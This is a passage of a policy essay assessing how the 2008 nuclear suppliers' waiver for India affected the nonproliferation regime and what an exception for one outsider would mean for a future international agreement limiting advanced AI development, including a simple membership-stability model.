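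Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, who advised the State Department on the negotiations, was one of the deal's defenders. In *Should the U.S. Sell Nuclear Technology to India?* (2005), he called the fear that other countries would demand similar deals groundless, because almost everyone recognised India as an exception. In *U.S.-India Atomic Energy Cooperation* (2006), his testimony to the US Senate, he said that India's good record on exports rested entirely on its own voluntary decisions, which the deal would turn into "formal and binding adherence". He thought it unreasonable to expect India to support the regime forever while the regime punished it.

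Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal in *Rethinking Nuclear Safeguards* (2006). He argued that India, Pakistan and Israel would not disarm outside a global or regional agreement, and that treating them as outsiders was no longer a realistic way to bring them in. In his view, the deal neither helped nor hindered India's weapons programme and gave India no new status. In the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA Secretary General elBaradei Supports Indian-US Nuclear Deal*, a critic replied that ElBaradei had not shown how the deal would advance his own goals. The critic also observed that supporters tended to focus on India and opponents on the global problem, although nearly everyone wanted both good relations with India and fewer nuclear weapons.

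### Membership, weapons and trade

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so in 2003 (Nielsen, 2007, *Engaging India, Israel and Pakistan in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*), before the India deal, so the deal cannot have been the reason. The treaty had 191 parties in May 2026 (United Nations, 2026, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Iran may still leave, but the lawmakers who favor withdrawal cite the bombing of its nuclear sites.

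No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since the waiver. An article in the Washington Post (2005) counted five nuclear powers in 1970 and nine in 2005, and cited an earlier estimate that there would be 25 by the end of the century. There are still nine. This is only weak evidence for the waiver's defenders, because new nuclear powers are so rare. Four in 35 years is about one every nine years. At that rate, one would expect two more between 2008 and 2026, with about a one in eight chance of seeing none. The waiver could therefore have raised the risk somewhat without changing this count.

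The NSG has granted no second waiver. A Pakistani journal article, *NSG Membership for India and Pakistan* (2019), criticized the group for still restricting trade with Pakistan and Israel. The group also tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing sales in 2011, contrary to what Einhorn's argument suggested. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), it asked buyers, among other things, to have an Additional Protocol or, until they did, suitable safeguards such as a regional inspection system. It did not extend this condition to ordinary reactor sales.

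Einhorn named two "special friends", Pakistan and Iran. Only Pakistan received reactors outside the rules, and China would most likely have sold them without the India exception. Russia did not need an exception to sell reactors to Iran, which is a treaty member, and in 2010 it voted for broader UN sanctions on Iran.

The waiver most clearly affected other suppliers' dealings with India. Warburg noted in the *Nonproliferation Review* that Japan and Australia debated whether to keep their bans on nuclear cooperation with India. Australia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2014, and Japan did so in 2016. They could hardly have done this without the waiver, though this was the kind of trade it was meant to permit. Neither country has offered such an agreement to Pakistan or Israel.

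The exception also brought smaller gains than its defenders expected. India's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol are binding, as Tellis predicted, but its test moratorium is still a policy it could abandon. ElBaradei hoped that American and Indian support would help bring about a treaty to end the production of bomb material, but Pakistan then cited the waiver as a reason to block the talks. He also wanted governments to find ways to enlist Pakistan and Israel in arms control, which they have not done. His interview with Varadarajan (2009), *The reality is that India will remain outside the NPT*, was right about India, which still has not joined the NPT.

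Einhorn thought four changes would make the deal a net gain for nonproliferation: an end to India's production of bomb material, more Indian help with Iran, a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and rules that applied to any country meeting set criteria. India did vote to report Iran to the Security Council, and the suppliers' 2011 guidelines ruled out those technology sales. But India still produces bomb material, and the exception still applies only to India.

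### The Review Conferences

Agreement at the treaty's Review Conferences is the one measure on which the regime has plainly deteriorated.

| Conference | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | No agreement | The agenda, earlier disarmament commitments and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Final document adopted | Members compromised, mainly over the Middle East |
| 2015 | No agreement | The United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
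| 2022 | No agreement | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station |
| 2026 | No agreement | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph about Iran |

The 2005 NPT review conference closed seven weeks before Bush and Singh announced their plan. Delegates had spent more than half of it arguing about procedure, partly because the United States did not want to reaffirm disarmament commitments it had accepted in 2000. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the causes of the 2015 and 2022 failures, neither of which was related to India.

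The 2026 conference opened in New York two months after the United States and Israel began their second military campaign against Iran. On the first day, the American delegation objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran for one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidencies. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft unusually early to leave time for bargaining. The draft contained long passages on Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement and on the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

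By midnight before the last day, Viet had reduced these to one paragraph. It was the only one still in brackets, which showed that members had not agreed on it. The text, reproduced in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), expressed "serious concern" about unresolved breaches of safeguards and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

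Iran had accepted almost the same words in the 2015 nuclear agreement, where it reaffirmed that it would never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, but it was getting relief from sanctions in return. In 2026 it would have accepted them at the insistence of a government that had just bombed it, in a document that did not criticise the bombing.

Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced one of the two governments to block it in public. He withheld it, saying he wanted to stay neutral. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the text and accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". He then proposed that members adopt seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, and the conference ended on 22 May without agreeing on any substantive text.

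Iran might not have been the only obstacle. To get close to agreement, Viet had dropped passages on North Korea, on safety at Zaporizhzhia and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had removed most of the specific commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) described the Iran conflict as the primary cause of failure but said another dispute could have had the same result. Elbahtimy found that weakening the draft had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it was adopted.

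The last three Review Conferences failed, the first time that three in a row had done so. Three of the seven conferences before the waiver ended without agreement (1980, 1990 and 2005), as have three of the four since. In 1995, members extended the treaty but could not agree on a review. The record is worse since 2008, but the timing does not suggest that India was the reason. The only success since the waiver came in 2010, when the waiver was most recent and members were still arguing about it in committee.

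Nuclear exports were not among the disputes that caused the later failures. Non-aligned governments still objected in 2026 to nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty, but the conference did not fail over it. Resentment of the waiver may have taken years to build up, but one would then expect exports to be among the disputes that caused those failures.

A better argument is that the waiver and the failed conferences have a common cause. Chatham House wrote that consensus becomes hard to sustain when powerful states think bilateral leverage serves their security better than collective rules. The United States showed a similar preference in 2005, when it put its partnership with India ahead of a rule it had championed. If so, the India deal was an early sign that large powers were treating the regime differently, and they would have continued to do so even if the suppliers had refused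 the waiver.

### Other requests for special terms

If the India exception had encouraged governments to seek their own, countries besides Pakistan should have asked for special terms and cited India. Israel came closest to doing this. In March 2007, while the United States was still seeking India's exemption, Israel gave the NSG a dozen criteria for deciding which countries could receive nuclear trade. The criteria became public that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007). Ynet reported that, according to some diplomats in Vienna, Israel had asked about an exemption like the one planned for India. A senior Israeli official denied that Israel wanted a waiver and said it had only proposed general rules to help countries outside the treaty buy less sensitive technology.

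The criteria suited Israel better than India. One required full compliance with all earlier nuclear cooperation agreements, and in the Arms Control Association's view, India had not complied because it used American material in its 1974 nuclear test. The criteria did not require a country to ratify the test ban treaty, which Israel has signed but not ratified, or to stop producing bomb material. Krishnaswami (2007), in *Israel playing spoilsport to Indo-US nuclear deal?*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the proposal threatened to complicate American plans for India.

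After the suppliers exempted only India, *Why India and Not Israel?* (2008), a commentary translated in Watching America, argued that neither the United States nor the other suppliers had a principled reason for treating the two countries differently. Israel never got a waiver, though the group later discussed closer relations with it, as Ynet reported. The timing and content of Israel's 2007 proposal make it very likely that the India precedent influenced what Israel asked for, even though Israeli officials did not publicly ask for India's terms. The precedent did not change what the suppliers allowed Israel. Tellis was wrong to expect no copycat demands, but so far he has been right that India would remain the only exception.

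The other three requests came from treaty members, which did not need a waiver of the 1992 rule. Their requests concerned enrichment and reprocessing, which the United States had long tried to keep from spreading. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S.-India Nuclear Ties* (2010) claimed that the India deal had made it harder for Washington to be strict in later agreements.

The United Arab Emirates is evidence against the view that the regime weakened. In 2009, a year after the waiver, it signed an agreement with the United States that permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. American officials and legislators came to call these strict terms the "gold standard". The agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if another country in the region gets better ones. India is not in the region, so its exemption could not trigger the clause, but Saudi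 Arabia's new agreement could. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association still said only that the Emirates might seek to renegotiate.

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade, and earlier talks stalled because it would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The agreement it signed in July 2026 drops both American conditions. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree to build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant could enrich uranium to 5 per cent and, after a further study, to 20 per cent. Enriching to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA would carry out extra inspections only at sites involved in the cooperation. The text does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology (Carnegie Endowment 2026).

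If the United States did supply it without an Additional Protocol, the transfer would go against the suppliers' 2011 guidelines, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington had pushed for those guidelines itself. In 2008 it asked the NSG's permission before trading with India, but the public assessment it sent to Congress with the Saudi agreement does not discuss the group's rules. President Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), dated 3 December, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, though the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

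Saudi officials compared their country with Iran. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible. The kingdom also wants to develop its own uranium and export nuclear fuel. The Arms Control Association lists India, Argentina and Brazil among the few countries with which Washington had agreed to cooperate without an Additional Protocol, but it does not report that Saudi Arabia compared itself with India. The Saudi agreement may set a dangerous precedent, as the association argues, without being a consequence of India's agreement.

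South Korea had asked for years to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, to reduce its nuclear waste and supply fuel for the reactors it exports. Washington refused until November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). It then said it supported "the process that will lead to" both activities for peaceful purposes (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). The two governments held their first talks on carrying this out in June 2026 (The Express Tribune, *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, 2026). They were still discussing changes to their nuclear agreement in September (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026).

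Commentators in South Korea cite the Saudi agreement as a precedent. Four days after Trump announced it, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used it to demand better terms. The Korea Economic Institute's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* also linked the Saudi and South Korean cases. The Saudi agreement cannot explain why Washington changed its policy on South Korea eight months earlier, but it may influence the terms South Korea now seeks. Nothing comparable connects the Saudi or South Korean requests to India.

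### What the measures cannot detect

Some of the damage critics feared would not appear in any of these counts. In 2007 the Arms Control Association warned that other countries might conclude that "global norms and treaties have little value". A government that reached that conclusion could stay in the treaty and vote as before, but put less effort into defending the treaty. The indifference Elbahtimy saw in New York would fit such a loss of trust, although he connected it with a draft that the nuclear-weapon states had stripped of commitments.

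Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association was among the most persistent opponents of the India deal, so if the waiver had caused a lasting loss of confidence in the treaty, he would be one of the people most likely to say so. But in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) blames the treaty's condition on the nuclear-weapon states' neglect of disarmament and on the American position at the conference, and does not mention India.

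Private demands are harder to rule out. Israel's proposal stayed secret for six months and became known only because documents surfaced. The Saudi agreement comes with two confidential letters. Officials may have invoked India as a precedent in other negotiations that nobody has reported, so the publicly known cases are a minimum.

Nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without the waiver, either. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement and the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals would all have strained the regime anyway. Other events may have hidden some of the waiver's effects. The Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, made many governments less interested in buying reactors, which gave them less reason to ask for special terms. Tellis (2023) concluded that the regime had survived the India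 agreement despite fears that it would be gutted. That is correct, but the regime could still be weaker than it would have been without the waiver.

Refusing India a waiver would also have carried risks, because India would have kept looking for uranium. The NSG might then have faced more sales like Russia's to Tarapur, which openly stretched the group's rule.

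## What an exception for one outsider would do to an AI agreement

The NPT had been in force for 38 years when the suppliers exempted India, and nearly every country had joined it. By contrast, as of December 2026 no binding global agreement limits the development of the most advanced AI systems, so no country can yet receive an exception or resent one. Any estimate of an exception's effects therefore has to rely on draft agreements, existing controls on AI chips and the nuclear record.

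Governments may soon start negotiating an AI agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

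The existing AI groupings are small. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration contains safety commitments but sets no shared limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign it, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The same month, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Neither group includes both leading AI powers, and the second is directed against one of them.

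### What draft agreements offer and deny outsiders

Researchers have drafted AI agreements that negotiators could start from. Several copy the nuclear bargain by offering access to technology in return for restraint. They would ration AI chips, the specialised processors that developers need in the thousands to train a leading model.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would also allow inspections of every cluster with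 more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Non-members would face a "presumption of denial" for chips and the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, though a stricter version could forbid that too. If a non-member seemed to be building a superintelligent system, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not require a departing state to hand over or disable equipment.

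In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a milder "Secure Chips Agreement". Countries could import the most advanced chips only if they regulated their AI developers and met the standards of a new international agency. A country that failed could qualify later by complying. Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides states into two classes. Belfield also names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent the limits.

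An outsider can weaken an agreement even without an exemption. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power used in training, while some less capable states stay out. One of those states might later acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would want to be free to respond. Finke therefore includes a right to withdraw at four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which developers have built a frontier data centre so far. Finke would leave the clause out if there were no such outsider.

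Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it difficult for it to join an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan does not belong to the NPT either, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest the same solution for AI. Unlike India, which got the benefits of membership without its main duty, Taiwan would take on the duties of a member without joining, so other countries would have little to envy.

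### Who would take each part

The countries involved in an AI dispute would depend on who signed the agreement first. Suppose the United States and China led a coalition like the one Scher and colleagues describe, and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. The UAE has the money and energy for large data centres, and the United States might want it as a partner badly enough to propose an exemption. Saudi Arabia would then be in Pakistan's position, with the same legal status as its neighbour and a strong wish to be treated as its equal. If India were the outsider, Pakistan could again be the country seeking equal treatment.

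China would be the most likely rival supplier. Most companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but China is developing its own supply chain. It could ask for a matching exemption for one of its partners, or sell without asking and say that an earlier contract covered the sale, as it did with reactors for Pakistan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that export controls shared among members are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

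The aggrieved members would be countries, plausibly including France, Japan and South Korea, that had capable AI companies and had accepted the training limit and the inspectors. Their loss would be easier to see than that of most NPT members, many of which never had the means to build a bomb. A French company that had stopped training larger models could see a competitor in Abu Dhabi train them on American chips.

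In nuclear diplomacy, such countries could also withhold their consent to new rules. Scher and colleagues would give a veto only to an executive council, which would begin with the United States and China. Other members could suggest amendments but not block them. A member outside the council with a grievance could therefore not stall the agreement as Pakistan has stalled the Conference on Disarmament, and could do little except comply half-heartedly or leave. Exceptions would also be easier to arrange. Washington had to win over 44 other governments to exempt India, but under this draft it would mainly have to persuade China, which would probably want an exemption for a friend of its own in return.

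### Exceptions to American chip controls since 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its recent changes to those controls show how governments make exceptions. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. The remaining countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, could each buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips, and a government could double that allowance by aligning its technology controls with Washington's.

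The ranking caused resentment at once. Poland, a NATO ally, objected to being put in the middle group, and the European Commission complained that the rule divided EU members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. One reason it gave was that assigning dozens of countries second-tier status would have harmed relations with them.

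Washington then dealt with buyers one at a time. That same week President Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. On a single day in November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to one company in each country, each capped at the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. The matching terms suggest that American officials expected either country to resent getting less than the other. But both governments had wanted the chips for years, so the terms do not show that one approval caused the other.

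China got its exceptions in steps. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent. Within five weeks the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began to consider applications case by case. Scher and colleagues rely on the same kind of presumption of refusal to keep chips from non-members.

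The first exception for China probably made the second easier, much as China's sale of two small reactors to Pakistan made it easier to sell larger ones later. But Nvidia also lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market, and American officials linked the H20 decision to trade talks over rare earths. They also argued that if American companies did not sell to the Gulf and China, the Chinese company Huawei would. Fear of a rival supplier was therefore a reason to make an exception, whereas critics of the nuclear exception had feared that it would encourage rival suppliers.

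All of these controls were one government's own rules, which it could change without asking anyone. No country had limited its AI development in exchange for chips, so none could leave an agreement in protest. The episodes are good evidence that giving countries different levels of access leads to complaints and that a seller's commitment to refuse sales can weaken quickly, but they cannot show whether an exception would make members leave an agreement.

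### An illustration with ten members

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when they would, but it can't predict outcomes. It borrows from research on environmental treaties, in which an agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In early models of this kind, only two or three countries would typically join without extra incentives, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

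Let each member pay a cost c, which covers the AI development it gives up and the inspections it accepts. In return it gets a benefit B, mainly access to chips and models. A country that leaves has a chance q of getting B from outside anyway, and it pays a penalty s. Staying is worth B − c and leaving is worth qB − s, so a member stays if

c ≤ B(1 − q) + s.

In this example, ten members have costs of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12, with B = 10 and s = 2. When outsiders have no chance of access (q = 0), the limit is 12 and everyone stays. An exception for one outsider raises q, because other countries start to think they might get one too. At q = 0.3 the limit falls to 9, and the three members with the highest costs leave. If each exit cuts B by 0.5, because the agreement now covers less of the world, B falls to 8.5 and the limit to 7.95. Two more members then leave, which lowers B to 7.5 and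 the limit to 7.25, and the remaining five stay.

If outsiders must give up something worth k to get access, for example by accepting some of the same restrictions, leaving is worth q(B − k) − s and the limit becomes B(1 − q) + s + qk. With k = 10, outsiders give up as much as access is worth, so the prospect of access gives nobody a reason to leave. The limit returns to 12 and all ten stay.

The same formula can describe countries deciding whether to join a new agreement. They have nothing to leave, so they face no exit penalty and s drops out. The last column of the table shows the result of starting with all ten countries and removing those that would not be better off joining, again cutting B by 0.5 for each one removed.

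| Chance of access from outside (q) | Price of access (k) | Existing members that stay | Countries that join a new agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | none | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | none | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

In this example, an agreement is most fragile when it is new. If outsiders could get an exception without giving anything in return, an established agreement would lose half its members, and a new one would be left with only two. Penalties for leaving can keep members in, just as requiring something from outsiders can. If the penalty s were 5 instead of 2, all ten existing members would stay at q = 0.3 even if outsiders gave nothing in return. Scher and colleagues in effect propose a very high s, since a country that left would lose its chips. They would also apply part of this penalty to countries that never joined, by allowing sanctions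 against them.

The model is also consistent with the nuclear record. Only one country has received a waiver since 2008, and a member that left the NPT would have faced suspicion and probably sanctions. A government thinking of leaving therefore had reason to estimate that q was close to zero and s was high, and with those values the model predicts that almost no country leaves. But the model leaves out resentment. A country may stay because it would not be better off outside, and still do less to make the agreement work. The model also treats all departures alike, although the exit of the United States or China would reduce B by far more than 0.5.

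### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Supply is more concentrated in AI than in nuclear trade. Belfield notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the NSG controls, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. A supplier that defied the others would usually depend on them for parts or equipment, which they could withhold. The nuclear suppliers could not put this pressure on China's reactor industry. China is again the likely exception in AI, because it has strong reasons to build a supply chain that does not depend on other countries.

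But concentration also gives the main supplier more power to make exceptions. Washington needed the NSG's consent to open the Indian market, but it could sell chips to the Gulf without any group's consent. Outsiders can also get around a chip ban by renting computing power abroad or downloading openly released models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and many of these are open and can't be recalled.

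AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so a supplier loses most of its leverage once it has sold one, though it can still withhold fuel. AI chips are useful for only a few years, and a buyer that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new ones. Members could therefore end an exception by refusing to sell the outsider the next generation of chips. But the chips already sold may become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, chips that were harmless when members approved the sale could, three years later, do work that would have required 27 times as many chips at the time of the sale.

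The NPT's cut-off date kept India from joining with its weapons. AI has no such date, and an AI agreement could define its classes of members by present conduct, so that any country could join by accepting the limits. Fewer countries would then need an exception. But the NPT's date also limited how many countries could claim one, since only India, Pakistan and Israel had built weapons outside the treaty. In AI, any country with enough money for a data centre could claim to be a special case, and more countries could do so as computing became cheaper.

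The most important difference is timing. By 2008 few countries could still choose to stay out of the NPT, whereas every country would be an outsider while an AI agreement was being founded. A government that expected a generous exemption could wait for one. The India case provides almost no evidence of how many countries would do this, because almost none were still in a position to wait. Its fairly reassuring record therefore applies better to an AI agreement that has existed for decades than to one governments are still trying to create.

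### The case for making an exception

An agreement that keeps its rules intact but lacks a leading AI power may achieve very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, keeping the rules equal is a good reason to refuse a concession to a country that is years behind, but that refusal is hard to defend when the outsider is China or the United States.

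The model can also represent this case. Suppose no one received an exception and the absence of a leading power reduced B from 10 to 6. Four members would leave at once, and departures would continue until only two remained. If exempting that power restored B to 10 but raised q to 0.3, five would stay, so the exception would be the better choice despite the damage it did.

That result depends on what the outsider gives in return. An exempted power that went on training whatever it liked would add nothing to B. India accepted inspection of more reactors but continued to make bomb material, and the nonproliferation regime could withstand this because it had worked for decades with India outside it. An AI agreement could not withstand a similar arrangement with a leading developer if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligent system anywhere would endanger everyone.

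The NPT suggests a better way to bring in the strongest states. Its largest exception, which allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, was part of the treaty from the start. Other governments have complained about this ever since, but they knew the terms when they joined. Scher and colleagues also give the United States and China special treatment from the start, through seats on the executive council, but hold both to the same training limit as everyone else. Such privileges would probably cause resentment, but no member could say that the founders had changed the terms after it joined.

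### Terms that could limit the damage

If governments decide to admit or exempt an outsider, the terms will matter more than the decision. Five kinds of terms have some support in the nuclear record.

**Published criteria** would let any country qualify by meeting the same conditions, as in Belfield's proposal. Pakistan's refusal to accept stricter terms than India's is the best argument for agreeing on criteria before granting the first exception, because the first deal becomes the minimum that everyone else demands. The risk is that criteria, unlike an exception for a named country, raise q to 1 for any country willing to meet them, so the number of members that stay depends on how demanding the criteria are. In the model, criteria with a price of 10 would keep all ten members. At a price of 5, only five would stay, the same number as under an exception with a price of 0 and q = 0.3. At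 a price of 0, all ten would leave. Grossi's draft terms for the NSG would have required almost nothing of India.

**In return for access**, an outsider has to accept restraint. India mostly offered policies it already followed. The United States took a share of Nvidia's revenue from China in return for granting an exception, but this did not limit what China could train. Under an AI agreement, an outsider could accept inspection of the data centres that house imported chips, or a cap on the size of its training runs.

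Suppliers could also build some of the conditions for an exception into the product. Belfield suggests exporting chips with limited connections between them, which makes it hard to join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes making chip exports conditional on safety, with hardware controls that would constrain even a hostile buyer. The nuclear equivalent came in 2011, when suppliers ruled out selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology but continued to sell it reactors. Such limits on chips would work only if the buyer could not remove them, and the technology to prevent removal is still immature.

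**An expiry date** would end an AI exception after, say, two or three years unless members agreed to continue it. The India waiver has no end date, and the NSG could revoke it only by consensus. Expiry dates suit AI better than nuclear power because buyers need new chips so often. Finke wants a fixed term for the whole agreement, five years with a possible extension of two, but warns that developers who expected it to lapse would use the time to prepare. An outsider with a temporary exception could likewise buy as many chips as possible before the deadline, so the exception would also need a limit on quantity.

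**A closed list of earlier deals** would prevent a repeat of the dispute over which reactor sales to Pakistan China had agreed before it joined the NSG. Many chip orders and data-centre contracts would already be signed when an AI agreement began. Governments could publish each one with the buyer, quantity and delivery date, and treat anything not on the list as new. Scher and colleagues propose a similar list for hardware, which would register every large cluster within 120 days, with serial numbers where available. They would also let people keep using existing models above the training limit but cap further training of those models at 10²³ operations, so that the exemption could not be used to develop new capabilities. A list does encourage a rush to sign deals before it closes, and China signed its contract for Chashma 2 just before it joined the NSG. The cut-off date would therefore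 need to be earlier than the end of the negotiations.

**A gain for existing members** would address the grievance directly. The India waiver gave NPT members nothing to make up for the advantage they lost. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, did better. It gave outsiders a strong reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with them, and it had a fund to help developing countries comply, as *From Particles to Policy* (2026) recounts. For AI, participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Members could reserve such pools for themselves and require any exempted outsider to pay into them. The outsider's payment would raise k for countries tempted to leave and B for those that stayed.

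Members might also ask for a promise that they would receive any better terms given to an outsider, a stronger version of the clause in the Emirates' nuclear agreement with the United States. This would discourage exceptions, because a government that wanted one would have to offer the same terms to every member. But if it went ahead anyway, the limits on training would loosen for all of them.
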